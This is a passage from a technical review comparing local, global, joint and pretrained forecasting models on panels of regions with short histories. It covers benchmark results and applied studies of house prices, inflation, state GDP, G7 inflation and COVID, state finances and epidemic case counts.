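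The series in the first two studies share no shocks, so pooling also looks better there than it would in a panel with national slumps. For the same reason, neither study can measure how much such slumps worsen a trained network's forecasts.

Epstein and colleagues' loan simulation, with N = 1,000 and T = 100, is closer in shape to a regional panel. Their network tracked the hidden factor well, but tracking a factor is easier than learning from 56 training dates how it will develop and how each region will respond.

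A direct test would be to train a joint network on the one-factor process described earlier, with 300 regions and 60 quarters. For a region with a loading of 1, forecasting from the region's own lag with known coefficients gives an MSFE of 1.72. A higher MSFE for the network would mean that it had lost more to estimation error than it gained from the other regions. The fair comparison would be with a regression on the region's own lag and the lagged national average.

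## Benchmark experiments that switch sharing on and off

An attention or graph network can beat a set of local models because it learns one set of weights from every region's data and because it uses other regions' recent values as inputs. Comparing local models with a global one tests the first reason, and comparing a global model with a joint one tests the second. Researchers have run both comparisons on public benchmarks. Many of the data sets used to compare local and global models have more series than dates, as the 300-region example does, but the standard panels for comparing global and joint models have at least 20 times as many dates as series.

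### Local against global

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested their theory on 17 collections of series. The table lists all but one, which comes from a physics experiment. Where series lengths vary within a collection, T is usually the average length that Ansari and colleagues give for the same data.

| Data | N | T |
|---|---|---|
| M1 contest: yearly / quarterly / monthly | 181 / 203 / 617 | 24 / 48 / 90 |
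| M3 contest: yearly / quarterly / monthly | 645 / 756 / 1,428 | 28 / 48 / 117 |
| M4 contest: yearly / quarterly / monthly | 23,000 / 24,000 / 48,000 | 37 / 100 / 234 |
| M4 contest: weekly / daily / hourly | 359 / 4,227 / 414 | 1,035 / 2,371 / 902 |
| Tourism: yearly / quarterly / monthly | 518 / 427 / 366 | 24 / 99 / 298 |
| CIF 2016 contest, monthly | 72 | 98 |
| Hospital patients, monthly | 767 | 84 |
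| Car part sales, monthly | 2,674 | 51 |
| Covid-19 deaths by region, daily | 56 | 90 |
| Cash machine withdrawals, daily | 111 | 791 |
| Retail product profits, weekly | 115,704 | 296 |
| Wikipedia page visits, daily | 115,084 | 803 |
| US economic indicators, monthly | 107 | 728 |
| Australian weather, daily | 3,010 | 14,296 |
| Road traffic, hourly | 963 | 10,392 (last 600 used) |
| Electricity use, hourly | 370 | 26,280 |
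| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 66 | 264 to over 35,000 |

The M contests mix series from many fields, such as business, economics and demography, so they are not panels of one quantity in many regions. The tourism, hospital and Covid data are closer to such panels.

The global models were deliberately simple, and none was tuned. The simplest was a linear autoregression fitted by least squares to all series at once. Others added squares and cubes of the lags, or used boosted trees or a neural network with five layers of 32 nodes. The local methods were standard automatic ones: ARIMA, which extends the autoregression with differencing and past forecast errors; exponential smoothing, which averages past values with the most weight on recent ones; and Theta, a version of exponential smoothing with a trend. The local methods were given the length of the seasonal cycle, while the global models received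 no information about seasons and had to infer the length.

On the monthly M1 series, the global linear model beat every local method once it had about 25 lags. It used 25 coefficients for all 617 series, whereas the ARIMA models needed about 1,600. Adding a 13th lag cut its error by almost 30%, likely because the model could then take last month's value and add the change between the same two months a year earlier. The quarterly equivalent needs only five lags, and a panel of 60 quarters is easily long enough for that.

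With enough lags, the global linear model beat the local methods on almost all the data sets. On the CIF 2016 series and the US indicators, it beat two of the three local methods. Extra lags made forecasts worse for car parts and retail profits, but on those data sets a global model with very few lags beat the local methods by a wide margin.

Some of these wins came from a favourable selection of series. To test long windows on four of the data sets, including the monthly M3 series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman dropped every series shorter than the window. When they kept all the monthly M3 series, the linear model never matched the local methods, and the network only came close. The wins on quarterly M3 and tourism data did not depend on dropping series.

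More flexible global models often did better still. On the 23,000 yearly M4 series, a model with 24 coefficients, for 12 lags and their squares, had a MASE of 3.01, which would have placed second in the contest. Splitting the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups, each with its own linear model, also reduced the error. Series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full set, so the gain must have come from the extra coefficients. But each group still had about 4,800 series, and ten groups of 30 regions would give each model much less data.

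Mixing very different series reduced accuracy. Montero-Manso and Hyndman combined all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, and forecast one step ahead with 12 lags. The global network's MASE was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for ARIMA. Adding each series' frequency and other descriptive features as inputs lowered the network's MASE to 0.760, negligibly better than ARIMA.

The local methods generally fitted the training data better than the global ones but lost more accuracy out of sample, as the theory predicts. However, most of these tests change the type of model as well as the sharing. The exception is the physics experiment, which used local and global linear models with the same number of lags to forecast the motion of a double pendulum. The global model was more accurate at most window lengths. Unlike data from any set of regions, these series all followed the same physical laws and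 had little noise.

Newer results are less favourable to global networks on short series. In 16 of the 27 forecasting tasks in Chronos Benchmark II, N is larger than the average T. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ansari and colleagues compared local methods, global networks trained separately for each task, and their own pretrained model. The skill score is the average percentage reduction in error, measured by MASE, relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season in the previous cycle.

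| Method | Type | Skill score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained, sharing on | 26.5% | 19.9 to 33.7 |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | Local | 19.6% | 12.4 to 27.4 |
| TFT | Global network | 19.2% | 12.2 to 26.1 |
| DeepAR | Global network | 18.4% | 12.0 to 24.9 |
| PatchTST | Global network | 17.7% | 10.9 to 24.5 |
| ARIMA | Local | 16.0% | 8.5 to 24.2 |

Training a global network on the panel was no better than combining a few local methods. The networks trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with many long, high-frequency series, PatchTST had a skill score of 15.1%, while the local ensemble's error was 53% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's. Neither comparison included the global linear model that did so well in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's tests, although that model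 would be a natural first choice for 300 regions.

### Global against joint

Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, fitted a linear model, boosted trees and five neural networks, each in a global and a joint version. Each forecast used the previous 96 values, or 36 for influenza. The table gives the mean absolute error of two of these seven models on forecasts covering 48 steps, or 24 for influenza.

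| Panel | N | T | Linear: joint | Linear: global | Transformer: joint | Transformer: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, hourly, 1 | 7 | 17,420 | 0.426 | 0.374 | 0.734 | 0.565 |
| Transformers, hourly, 2 | 7 | 17,420 | 0.645 | 0.302 | 0.829 | 0.347 |
| Transformers, 15-minute, 1 | 7 | 69,680 | 0.427 | 0.382 | 0.458 | 0.407 |
| Transformers, 15-minute, 2 | 7 | 69,680 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.404 | 0.254 |
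| Exchange rates | 8 | 7,588 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.571 | 0.227 |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 0.219 | 0.229 | 0.343 | 0.232 |
| Electricity use | 321 | 26,304 | 0.488 | 0.275 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Road traffic | 862 | 17,544 | Not feasible | 0.428 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| Influenza | 7 | 966 | 0.955 | 1.163 | 1.508 | 1.348 |

The first four panels record the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers. The Transformer in the column headings is an attention network.

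The global version's mean absolute error was more than 10% lower than the joint version's in 92 of 120 comparisons and more than 10% higher in four, all on influenza data. The average reduction ranged from 20% for the linear model to 34% for a simple feed-forward network. The 34% falls to 26% without the traffic data, where the joint network clearly failed, with an error over 60 times that of the global network.

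In these tests, the joint linear model differs from the global one in two ways. It uses the other series' histories as inputs, and it fits separate coefficients for each series it predicts instead of sharing them. On the traffic data it would need about 3.4 billion weights for a 48-step forecast, compared with 4,608 for the global version. Its poor results therefore do not show that other series' histories are useless. A cleaner test would keep the shared coefficients and add one input, such as the lagged average of neighbouring regions.

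The influenza panel is the most interesting exception because it has the shortest history. Its joint linear model had the lowest error of all 14 versions. But that model had only 252 inputs, from seven closely related series of counts and rates of patients with the same kind of illness. With 300 regions, the same window would give 10,800 inputs.

### Capacity, robustness and drift

Han and colleagues explain their results by splitting a model's expected error into two parts:

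error of the fitted model = (error of the fitted model − lowest error possible with that type of model) + lowest error possible with that type of model

A joint model can represent everything the global model can and more, so the part of its error due to limited capacity is smaller. The other part, called a lack of robustness, was larger for joint models. The proposed explanation is drift, a change in the behaviour of the series between training and testing.

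Their argument uses autocorrelations, the correlations between a series and its earlier values. If all series have the same variance, the best coefficients for a global linear model depend only on the autocorrelations averaged across series. The best coefficients for a joint model depend on every series' autocorrelations and on the correlations between series. Suppose the correlation between consecutive quarters' growth falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in half the regions and rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the other half. A global model with one lag learns the average, 0.6, which is still the right coefficient after the change. Coefficients learned separately for each region are all off by 0.2 after the change.

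Han and colleagues measured drift in the benchmark data by summing the squared changes in autocorrelation between the training and test periods. In seven of the nine panels, the average autocorrelations drifted less than those of most individual series. For electricity use, the drift of the average was about 500 times smaller than that of the series that drifted most, and for traffic it was about 8,000 times smaller.

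Part of this is arithmetic, because the squared change in an average can never exceed the average squared change. If changes in the 862 series were independent and of similar size, the first would be about 862 times smaller than the second. Changes that all regions share do not cancel. If a new mortgage rule cut the correlation by 0.2 everywhere, the global coefficient would also be wrong by 0.2. Separate local models would suffer from region-specific drift too, so the argument supports pooling coefficients but is not evidence against using neighbours' data.

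The first part of the error also includes ordinary estimation error, which occurs even without drift and would by itself ruin an unrestricted joint model in the 300-region example.

Han and colleagues' remedy, Predict Residuals with Regularization, trains a joint model to predict residuals and penalises its complexity. They report that it beat both the original joint models and the global ones in most cases. This suggests that the other series contained useful information that the original joint models could not exploit. The result is also consistent with the theory that a joint model needs shrinkage, although these panels had thousands of dates for choosing the penalty.

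Sharing information across series helped less in a 2025 test of Chronos-2, a pretrained model. In the first Chronos-2 report, Ansari and colleagues used 26 tasks from the fev-bench benchmark in which several linked series are forecast together without outside predictors. Sharing improved the forecasts only modestly. Even with sharing off, Chronos-2 beat Toto-1.0, a pretrained model designed to combine series.

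Ansari and colleagues suggest that a long enough history of one series can provide much of the information that the other series would add. For example, if London's booms always reach Reading later, Reading's own past already contains traces of earlier London booms. All 26 tasks have more dates than series, with 7 to 100 series per group and 103 to 69,680 dates. The task most like a regional panel has 51 US economic series over 266 quarters. With 60 quarters, a region's own past would provide much less of this information, so data from other regions could be more useful, but learning how to use it would also be harder.

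### Chronos-2 with and without other series

Chronos-2 allows a cleaner comparison than Han and colleagues' models because it has the same parameters whether it forecasts series separately or in groups. In the 2026 version, Ansari and colleagues report that group attention raised the skill score across all 100 fev-bench tasks by 4.1 percentage points, equivalent to 6% to 7% lower error. However, 42 of those tasks include outside predictors, such as promotions or weather forecasts, which the model does not use when group attention is off. In the 2025 report, the gains were largest on these tasks.

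The 2026 version also compares two models trained from scratch, one with group attention and one without. Both went through only the first of Chronos-2's two training stages, so their scores are slightly lower than the final model's. The skill scores below use MASE.

| Benchmark | N | T | Without group attention | With group attention | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench, 100 tasks | 1 to 30,490 | 21 to 198,600 | 31.1% | 35.2% | 6.0% |
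| Chronos Benchmark II, 27 tasks | 5 to 100,014 | 24 to 231,052 | 23.4% | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| GIFT-Eval, 97 tasks | 1 to 48,000 | 37 to 140,256 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 1.2% |

Chronos Benchmark II has the shortest histories, mostly averaging under 300 dates, and its series have no outside predictors. Both versions of the paper describe the benefit of sharing as especially strong on this benchmark. In this table, the benefit is larger than on GIFT-Eval but only about 2%.

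Training with a tenth of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, raised the skill score on Chronos Benchmark II from 25.0% to 26.5%, about the same gain as group attention. Halving the patch length from 16 dates to 8 raised it to 28.2%, but shorter patches made forecasts worse on GIFT-Eval, so the final model uses 16. For a panel of 60 quarters, a version with shorter patches might help more than adding other regions.

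Leakage from pretraining is unlikely to explain the good results on short series. Ansari and colleagues trained a version on synthetic data alone, and it scored 24.6% on the same benchmark. Leakage would also affect forecasts both with and without sharing, so it would distort the difference between their scores less than the scores themselves.

The 2026 version adds practical limits that matter for wide panels:

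- Sharing across separate series is off by default, so that each series gets an independent forecast. Switching it on can make forecasts worse when the series are unrelated or behave very differently.
- The model trained on groups of at most 32 series. Benefits extended to about 256 in practice, so 300 regions would need at least two groups.
- Accuracy deteriorates with fewer than about ten past values.
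- For short histories of monthly or less frequent data, Ansari and colleagues recommend comparing the model with statistical methods, which may be competitive.

One test does use a short regional panel, the quarterly Australian tourism data described earlier (N = 89, T = 36). Ansari and colleagues used a pretrained model to forecast the most detailed series together as one group, then summed the forecasts to get the state and national totals. The median scaled quantile loss, an error measure for the whole predicted distribution, was 0.56 on this panel and 0.60 on the monthly panel (N = 555, T = 228). Both were lower than the losses of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a hierarchical network trained from scratch on each panel. This is good evidence for using a pretrained model on such data, but it does not isolate the effect of sharing.

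Few of the other results come from panels like this. Of the 32 fev-bench tasks without linked targets or outside predictors, eight have more series than dates. They include carbon emissions for 191 countries over 60 years, life expectancy for 237 countries and country groups over 74 years, and weekly Covid cases for 214 UK local authorities over 104 weeks. Separate results for these eight would be more informative about regional forecasting than the benchmark averages.

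### What a gain from other regions can mean

Adding other regions can improve a forecast even if they share no latent factor with the target. The M1, M3 and M4 series make up eight of the 27 tasks in Chronos Benchmark II. They come from unrelated fields, so many of the series in a batch are unlikely to move together. The model may instead use them as examples of how strongly such series trend or how regular their seasons are. Ansari and colleagues also describe the model as retrieving relevant patterns from other series. If so, the gain would come from partial pooling rather than common shocks.

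Tests of latent-factor networks leave the same question open. Nguyen and Quanz's traffic test, for example, showed only a slight gain from extra latent series. Roads share a strong daily cycle, which a model could learn from the hour of the day without data from other roads. Changing the number of latent series also does not remove the other roads' data from the forecast, so the test cannot measure what those data contribute.

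Another weakness is that each task in Chronos Benchmark II has a single forecast window. The 767 hospital series are tested on one stretch of 12 months, so a single unusual event could dominate the average error.

A forecaster with a regional panel can separate resemblance from shared movement by running the same model on four sets of inputs:

1. The region's own history.
2. That history plus the other regions' histories.
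3. That history plus the other regions' histories, each shifted by a different number of years, with values moved past the end wrapped round to the start.
4. That history plus the lagged national average.

The shift preserves most of each region's typical behaviour, including its seasons, but misaligns the dates. It must use only data from before the forecast date. If the third set helps as much as the second, the benefit comes from resemblance between regions. If only the second helps, the timing matters, and the fourth set shows whether one average captures most of the gain.

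## Applied comparisons: house prices, inflation, public finances and retail demand

US house prices come closer to the example of 300 regions and 60 quarters than most of the benchmark data sets. Pesaran and colleagues forecast price growth one quarter ahead in N = 362 metropolitan areas, fitting each model to T = 60 quarters. Every method uses the five-coefficient equation described earlier. The methods differ only in how much the estimates for one area draw on data from the others, so any difference in accuracy comes from pooling.

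### House prices in 362 areas

The price indices come from the mortgage company Freddie Mac and run from 1975 to early 2023. Pesaran and colleagues adjusted them for consumer price inflation and dropped 15 areas that had no neighbour within 100 miles. The table compares the methods over all 128 forecasts per area.

| Method | MSFE relative to separate estimation | Areas where it beats separate estimation | Areas where it is the worst method |
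|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimation | 1.00 | – | 57% |
| Full pooling | 0.92 | 61% | 16% |
| Fixed effects | 0.94 | 59% | 25% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% |
| Combination, common weight | 0.92 | 94% | 0% |
| Combination, area-specific weights | 0.92 | 94% | 0.6% |

Full pooling cut the average MSFE by 8%, but it did worse than separate estimation in more than a third of areas, sometimes by a wide margin. The partial pooling methods achieved a similar average reduction, with gains in nearly all areas. Empirical Bayes, which gives noisier local estimates less weight, was significantly better than separate estimation in 209 areas and significantly worse in two. Full pooling was significantly better in 60 and significantly worse in six. Because areas share shocks, these counts overstate the evidence.

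The ranking changed in quarters when an area's own model forecast growth within a tenth of a standard deviation of its past mean. In those quarters, compared with separate estimation, the MSFE was 16% higher for full pooling and 19% higher for fixed effects, but still 4.5% lower for empirical Bayes. Part of this reversal is expected in theory, because near the predictors' means a common constant raises forecast error more than errors in the local slopes do.

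That does not explain the result for fixed effects, which gives each area its own constant. The result may be due to how the quarters were selected. Local forecasts are sometimes extreme because the local coefficients are badly estimated, and keeping only the quarters with unremarkable local forecasts excludes those failures. The subset is also small, with about ten quarters per area if the forecasts follow a normal distribution.

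### Inflation in 187 price categories

Pesaran and colleagues repeated the exercise on US consumer prices, with N = 187 categories and T = 60 months in each window. They made up to 599 forecasts per category between 1973 and 2022. The equation has seven coefficients: a constant, the category's own lags at 1, 2 and 12 months, one factor estimated by principal components, and two bond-market spreads. These predictors explain about 20% of the variance, compared with more than 80% for house prices.

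| Method | MSFE relative to separate estimation | Categories where it beats separate estimation | Categories where it is the worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimation | 1.00 | – | 44% |
| Full pooling | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Fixed effects | 0.88 | 51% | 17% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |
| Combination, common weight | 0.93 | 73% | 0% |
| Combination, category-specific weights | 0.90 | 97% | 0% |

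Full pooling had the lowest average MSFE but did worse than separate estimation in most categories. This is probably because volatile categories dominate both the average MSFE and the sum of squared errors that pooled least squares minimises, so the common coefficients suit those categories best. Choosing full pooling for its average MSFE would therefore make most of the 187 forecasts less accurate than separate estimation would.

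In both panels, the average gain is about as large as the error added by estimating separate coefficients. With five coefficients and 60 rows, this error is 9% of the noise variance by the textbook formula for over-fitting, so eliminating it would lower the MSFE by about 8.5%. With seven coefficients, the reduction would be 12%. Empirical Bayes gained slightly more than 8.5%, perhaps because predictors moved far outside their usual range in the housing crash and the pandemic, when errors in the slopes add most to forecast error.

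Pesaran and colleagues also report that averaging the separate and pooled forecasts with equal weights worked quite well in both applications. This is useful for a short panel because there are no weights to estimate.

### State GDP with as few as 16 quarters

In *Panel Data Nowcasting*, Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy (2020) forecast annual GDP growth in N = 50 US states from much shorter histories. They began with T = 16, 24 or 32 quarters and added each new quarter as they moved through the test period. The table gives the MSFE for forecasts three quarters beyond the latest available GDP figure. The pooled models use common slopes and a separate constant for each state.

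| Model | Starting with 16 quarters | Starting with 24 | Starting with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lag, separate | 7.37 | 5.98 | 3.91 |
| Own lag, pooled | 6.10 | 5.25 | 4.03 |
| Own lag and employment, separate | 7.00 | 5.48 | 3.97 |
| Own lag and employment, pooled | 5.21 | 4.56 | 3.08 |

For the model that uses only the state's own lag, pooling lowered the MSFE by 17% with the shortest histories and raised it by 3% with the longest. Theory predicts this crossover, but the three columns also cover different test periods, of 33, 25 and 17 quarters.

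With an initial sample of 32 quarters, adding monthly employment figures for each state lowered the pooled model's MSFE by 24% but raised that of the separate models by 2%. Pooling made the extra predictor useful because the forecaster had to estimate its effect once instead of 50 times. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the pooled model also includes a bias correction.

The correction addresses a bias that adding more regions doesn't reduce. Fixed-effects estimation subtracts each state's average, calculated from a few quarters that include the outcomes themselves. This makes the estimated carry-over from one quarter to the next too low by roughly (1 + carry-over)/T, where T is the number of quarters. If the true carry-over is 0.5, the estimate is too low by about 0.09 with 16 quarters and 0.03 with 56. Correcting for this bias and changing the rule for choosing the number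 of lags lowered the MSFE by 5% to 10%.

In the test starting with 16 quarters, adding national GDP growth as a predictor raised the MSFE of the separate employment models from 7.00 to 10.79, but that of the pooled model only from 5.21 to 5.44. National growth has the same value in every state in a given quarter, so pooling provides no new dates from which to learn its effect. The house-price equation also includes a national average, but Pesaran and colleagues had 60 quarters for each estimate.

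Smaller groups did not help much either. Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy divided the states into the four census regions, of 9 to 16 states each, and compared estimates of the latest unpublished quarter. Pooling all 50 states usually gave an MSFE 5% to 10% lower than pooling within a region. A few models did slightly better with the nine north-eastern states alone. Grouping states by industrial structure, or estimating the groups from the data, did not change the overall result.

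The benefits of pooling varied between states. Starting with 16 quarters, the separate employment model had an MSFE of 5.99 in Florida, compared with 2.59 for the pooled model. In California the separate model was better, at 1.90 against 2.10. With so few dates, a forecaster could not have known beforehand in which states the separate model would do better.

### A deep pooled network for the G7

All the models so far are linear. Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting with Deep Pooled Panel Neural Networks*, replace the linear equation with a feed-forward network that has the same weights for every country. They subtract each country's average from its outcomes, stack the data from all countries, and minimise the mean squared error. In the applications, each country's forecast uses that country's own predictors, so this is a global model. The tests cover only the G7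 countries, so they show whether pooling helps a nonlinear model but not how such a model performs on a wide, short panel.

At each step, Chronopoulos and colleagues train on the first 80% of the available dates and use the rest to choose the network's settings. They consider 1 to 15 hidden layers and 5 to 30 nodes per layer, and also choose the learning rate and a dropout rate of up to 10%. Training uses early stopping. The main results come from networks without the optional lasso penalty on the weights.

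There are three benchmarks. The first is a set of networks identical to the pooled one, except that each trains on one country. The second is a linear panel VAR with the same lag coefficients in every country. The third is a one-lag autoregression for each country.

For COVID-19, the target is daily new cases per 100,000 people, averaged over seven days. The predictors include past cases, deaths, tests and vaccinations. T grows from about 320 days to 1,000. For inflation, the predictors are past headline, core and energy inflation and the change in unemployment. T grows from 48 quarters to about 120. The table gives each model's root mean squared error relative to the one-lag autoregression, averaged over the seven countries.

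| Target and horizon | Pooled network | Country-specific networks | Linear panel VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 7 days | 0.77 | 2.81 | 0.85 |
| COVID-19 cases, 21 days | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Inflation, 8 quarters | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Pooling greatly improved the network's seven-day COVID forecasts. The network had almost three times the error of a one-lag autoregression when trained on one country, but 23% less error than the autoregression when trained on all seven. The pooled network was only modestly more accurate than the linear panel VAR at seven days, and the VAR did better in Germany and Japan. At 21 days the network was much more accurate in every country, but part of that lead may come from the forecasting procedure. The networks learn to predict 21 days ahead directly, whereas the linear models forecast one day at a time,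 so their errors compound over the 21 steps.

The advantage at seven days also depended on the phase of the pandemic. From May to December 2022, when cases were lower and steadier, the one-lag autoregression beat the pooled network in all seven countries. In the United States, its error was less than a third of the network's.

For inflation, by contrast, both kinds of network were far more accurate than the linear models, and pooling added little further accuracy on average. Outside Japan, the pooled network beat the country-specific ones in 19 of 24 comparisons (six countries at four horizons), but few of the differences were statistically significant. When the test period ends in 2019, the count falls to 14. Much of the benefit of pooling therefore came from the inflation surge after the pandemic, a shock that six of the seven countries shared.

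Japan was the exception because its inflation rose much less. The pooled network had learned from the other countries and forecast too much inflation for Japan. Over the full period, its error for Japan was 8% to 24% higher than the autoregression's, depending on the horizon, while the Japan-only network's was 13% to 24% lower. Before the pandemic, pooling had helped Japan too, at horizons of one and two quarters. Pooling can improve a region's forecasts for years and then make them worse when the region escapes a common shock. The network had no input that identified the country, and adding a short vector for each country might have reduced the error.

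The inflation gains are large enough to warrant some caution. For the United States, the pooled network's error was 0.56 standard deviations one quarter ahead and 0.58 eight quarters ahead. Forecast errors normally grow with the horizon, and to be this accurate, a network with four ordinary predictors would have had to predict much of the 2021–22 surge two years early. The comparison between the two kinds of network is more informative, because anything that made one look too accurate probably had a similar effect on the other.

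### Extra predictors and missing penalties

Chronopoulos and colleagues also added nine measures of government restrictions, such as school and workplace closures, to the COVID models. At the seven-day horizon, this lowered the pooled network's error in all seven countries, by 7% to 17%. In the country-specific networks, the same measures raised the error in four countries and lowered it in three. As with the state employment figures, the extra predictors reliably reduced error only when the model could learn their effects from several places. A single index that combined the nine measures made the pooled network worse in five countries, so the index's weights also mattered.

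In tests with the restriction measures, the lasso penalty made the pooled network much less accurate. Depending on the country and the measures used, the network without a penalty had an error 19% to 46% lower at seven days. Chronopoulos and colleagues attribute this to double descent, the second fall in error described earlier. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because they did not test how error changes with network size, which would reveal a second descent. Also, with 36 inputs, the networks they considered have between about 190 and 14,000 weights, while the number of training examples grows from roughly 1,800 to 5,500, so some of the networks were too small to be over-parameterised.

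The penalty could also be tuned close to zero, so well-tuned penalised networks should have done almost as well as the unpenalised ones. Their large losses suggest that the validation dates were a poor guide to the test dates. Early stopping and dropout regularised even the unpenalised networks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that tuning a penalty on a short validation period is risky than that a network needs no regularisation.

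### State finances and region vectors

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2025) tested pooled networks on more regions in *Panel Machine Learning with Mixed-Frequency Data*. They estimated annual revenue growth, spending growth and deficits for N = 48 US states, using data that begin in 1958. The test period runs from 2000 to 2020, and at its start T is about 42 years, slightly smaller than N.

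The predictors are quarterly, so they show how the economy is developing before the annual accounts appear. Each state has three indicators of its own: unemployment, personal income and an index of economic activity. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues add more than 200 national series. The panel has about 2,000 state-years for learning how budgets respond to state conditions, but only 42 different years of national conditions.

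Their design varies the type of model and the degree of pooling separately. The models include linear regressions with ridge or lasso penalties, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. For each type, they compare these ways of using the panel:

- a separate model for each state, with only that state's indicators and the national series
- a separate model for each state, with the indicators of all states
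- one model for all states, with inputs that identify the state
- one model for each group of states, with groups based on geography, party, income per head or similarity in past budgets

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that neural networks with an embedding for each state (the learned region vectors described earlier) consistently performed best, especially when trained on the pooled data. The gains appeared in most states and were largest for spending and deficits, which fluctuate more than revenue. Models fitted to single states tended to be unstable. The researchers conclude that nonlinearity and pooling are complementary, since the combination did better than either alone.

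Of these studies, this one gives the most direct support for using a pooled network with region vectors on a panel where N is about as large as T. The vectors also offer a way to address the problem with Japan in the G7 test. However, annual budgets depend heavily on economic conditions in the same year, and the quarterly predictors contain some information about those conditions. House-price forecasts made one quarter ahead have no such information about the quarter being forecast.

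### What each comparison held fixed

The studies differ in how well they separate the effect of pooling from the effects of other changes to the model. T in the table is the length of the history used for fitting.

| Comparison | N | T | What differs between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 362 | 60 quarters | Pooling |
| Price categories | 187 | 60 months | Pooling |
| State GDP, own lag only | 50 | 16 to 48 quarters | Pooling |
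| G7, pooled and country-specific networks | 7 | 320 to 1,000 days; 48 to 120 quarters | Pooling |
| G7, pooled network and linear panel VAR | 7 | As above | Nonlinearity, and direct or repeated forecasts |
| State finances | 48 | 42 to 62 years | Pooling and model type, varied separately |

The studies of the two panels with far more regions than dates tested only linear models. The neural network studies used panels with either seven countries or about as many states as years. A pooled network might improve on the 10% gain from empirical Bayes in the house-price panel, but none of these studies tested one on that panel.

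Retail panels can contain even more series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's test used 115,704 retail series, but it does not isolate the effect of pooling because it also changed the type of model. A cleaner test would fit the same short-memory equation to each product separately.

None of the comparisons measures how much other regions' recent outcomes improve forecasts when used as inputs, because the house-price models all include the neighbours' average and the G7 networks all leave out other countries' data. A simple test for house prices would be to drop the neighbouring, regional and national averages from the equation, keep the empirical Bayes estimation, and see how much the MSFE rises.

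## Applied comparisons: disease, mortality and crop yields

Crop yields provide a test of deep networks on panels with far more regions than dates, which the economic studies lacked. There are thousands of farming districts, and each usually reports one yield a year. Disease and mortality records usually have more dates than regions, but researchers have used them to compare training on one country with training on many, and to apply models to places with little history of their own.

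### Forty epidemic panels

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 panels of case counts for eight diseases, including Covid-19, dengue, influenza and tuberculosis. The number of series (N) ranges from 4 to 107 and the number of dates (T) from 60 to 2,088, and every panel has more dates than series. Forecast horizons range from 7 to 30 days for daily counts, 4 to 12 weeks for weekly counts and 6 to 24 months for monthly counts.

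Two pretrained forecasters did best of the 15 models. At the shortest horizon, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.0 on MASE, and Google's TimesFM had an average rank of 2.4. KAN, a network that learns its activation functions instead of using fixed ones, was third (5.7), followed by random forests (6.0) and XGBoost (6.3). Every other model had an average rank of 8.8 or worse, including a recurrent network (9.4) and a Transformer (10.2) trained from scratch.

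The table gives the MASE at the shortest horizon for four of the shortest panels. DeepAR is another recurrent network trained from scratch.

| Panel | N | T | Share of zeros | Chronos-2 | TimesFM | Random forest | KAN | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, Chinese provinces | 31 | 60 months | 0% | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.28 | 8.41 |
| Covid-19, Spain | 19 | 65 days | 7% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
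| Chikungunya, Brazil | 27 | 72 months | 45% | 0.72 | 0.29 | 1.51 | 4.76 | 0.75 |
| Covid-19, Chile | 15 | 97 days | 71% | 1.31 | 1.83 | 2.94 | 3.02 | 1.13 |

The pretrained forecasters were less reliable on short panels with many zeros. In Chile, DeepAR beat both of them. In Brazil, TimesFM had by far the lowest MASE, but its mean absolute error was 35 cases, compared with 21 for TSMixer, a simple feed-forward network. MASE divides the error by the size of past changes in each series, so the two measures give different weight to states with few cases.

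DeepAR's poor result on Chinese tuberculosis looks like a failure of training rather than of the model. Its symmetric percentage error was 199.9%, and a forecast of zero would score 200%, so it was forecasting almost no tuberculosis in provinces that recorded about 2,000 cases a month on average. Three other networks failed in the same way. Panja and colleagues used default settings and 50 passes through the data, with 24 past values as inputs and the next 12 as targets. Setting aside the last six of the 60 months for testing leaves only 19 such windows. If the software processes all 19 together, 50 passes adjust the weights only 50 times, too few for the forecasts to reach the scale of the data. This is under-fitting rather than over-fitting, and rescaling the counts might have fixed it.

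With 24 of the 60 months held out for testing, random forests, XGBoost and a linear model beat the pretrained forecasters on the same panel. The remaining 36 months make exactly one training window. A random forest trained on one example can only repeat that example's outcome, which here is the last 12 months before the test. Repeating those months is a sensible forecast for a disease with a yearly cycle, but it involves little machine learning.

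The results for the benchmark's only simple statistical method also look doubtful. Panja and colleagues describe it as a random walk, which repeats the last known value. In Belgium, where the Covid-19 data end in October 2023, its average error over seven days was 291 cases a day per series, compared with about 4 for the best models. A random walk could have an error that large only if cases had collapsed overnight. The figure looks more like the error of a long-run average, so beating this method is weak evidence of skill. The comparison omits exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a seasonal naive forecast.

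The benchmark does not isolate the effect of sharing information across regions. The 2024 version of TimesFM that Panja and colleagues cite forecasts each series from its own history, and it did almost as well as Chronos-2, which can combine series. Pretraining therefore seems to explain most of the two models' lead. Leakage could explain some of it, because every panel ends by mid-2024, before Chronos-2 was released, so the test periods could have been in its training data.

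### One country's data or many

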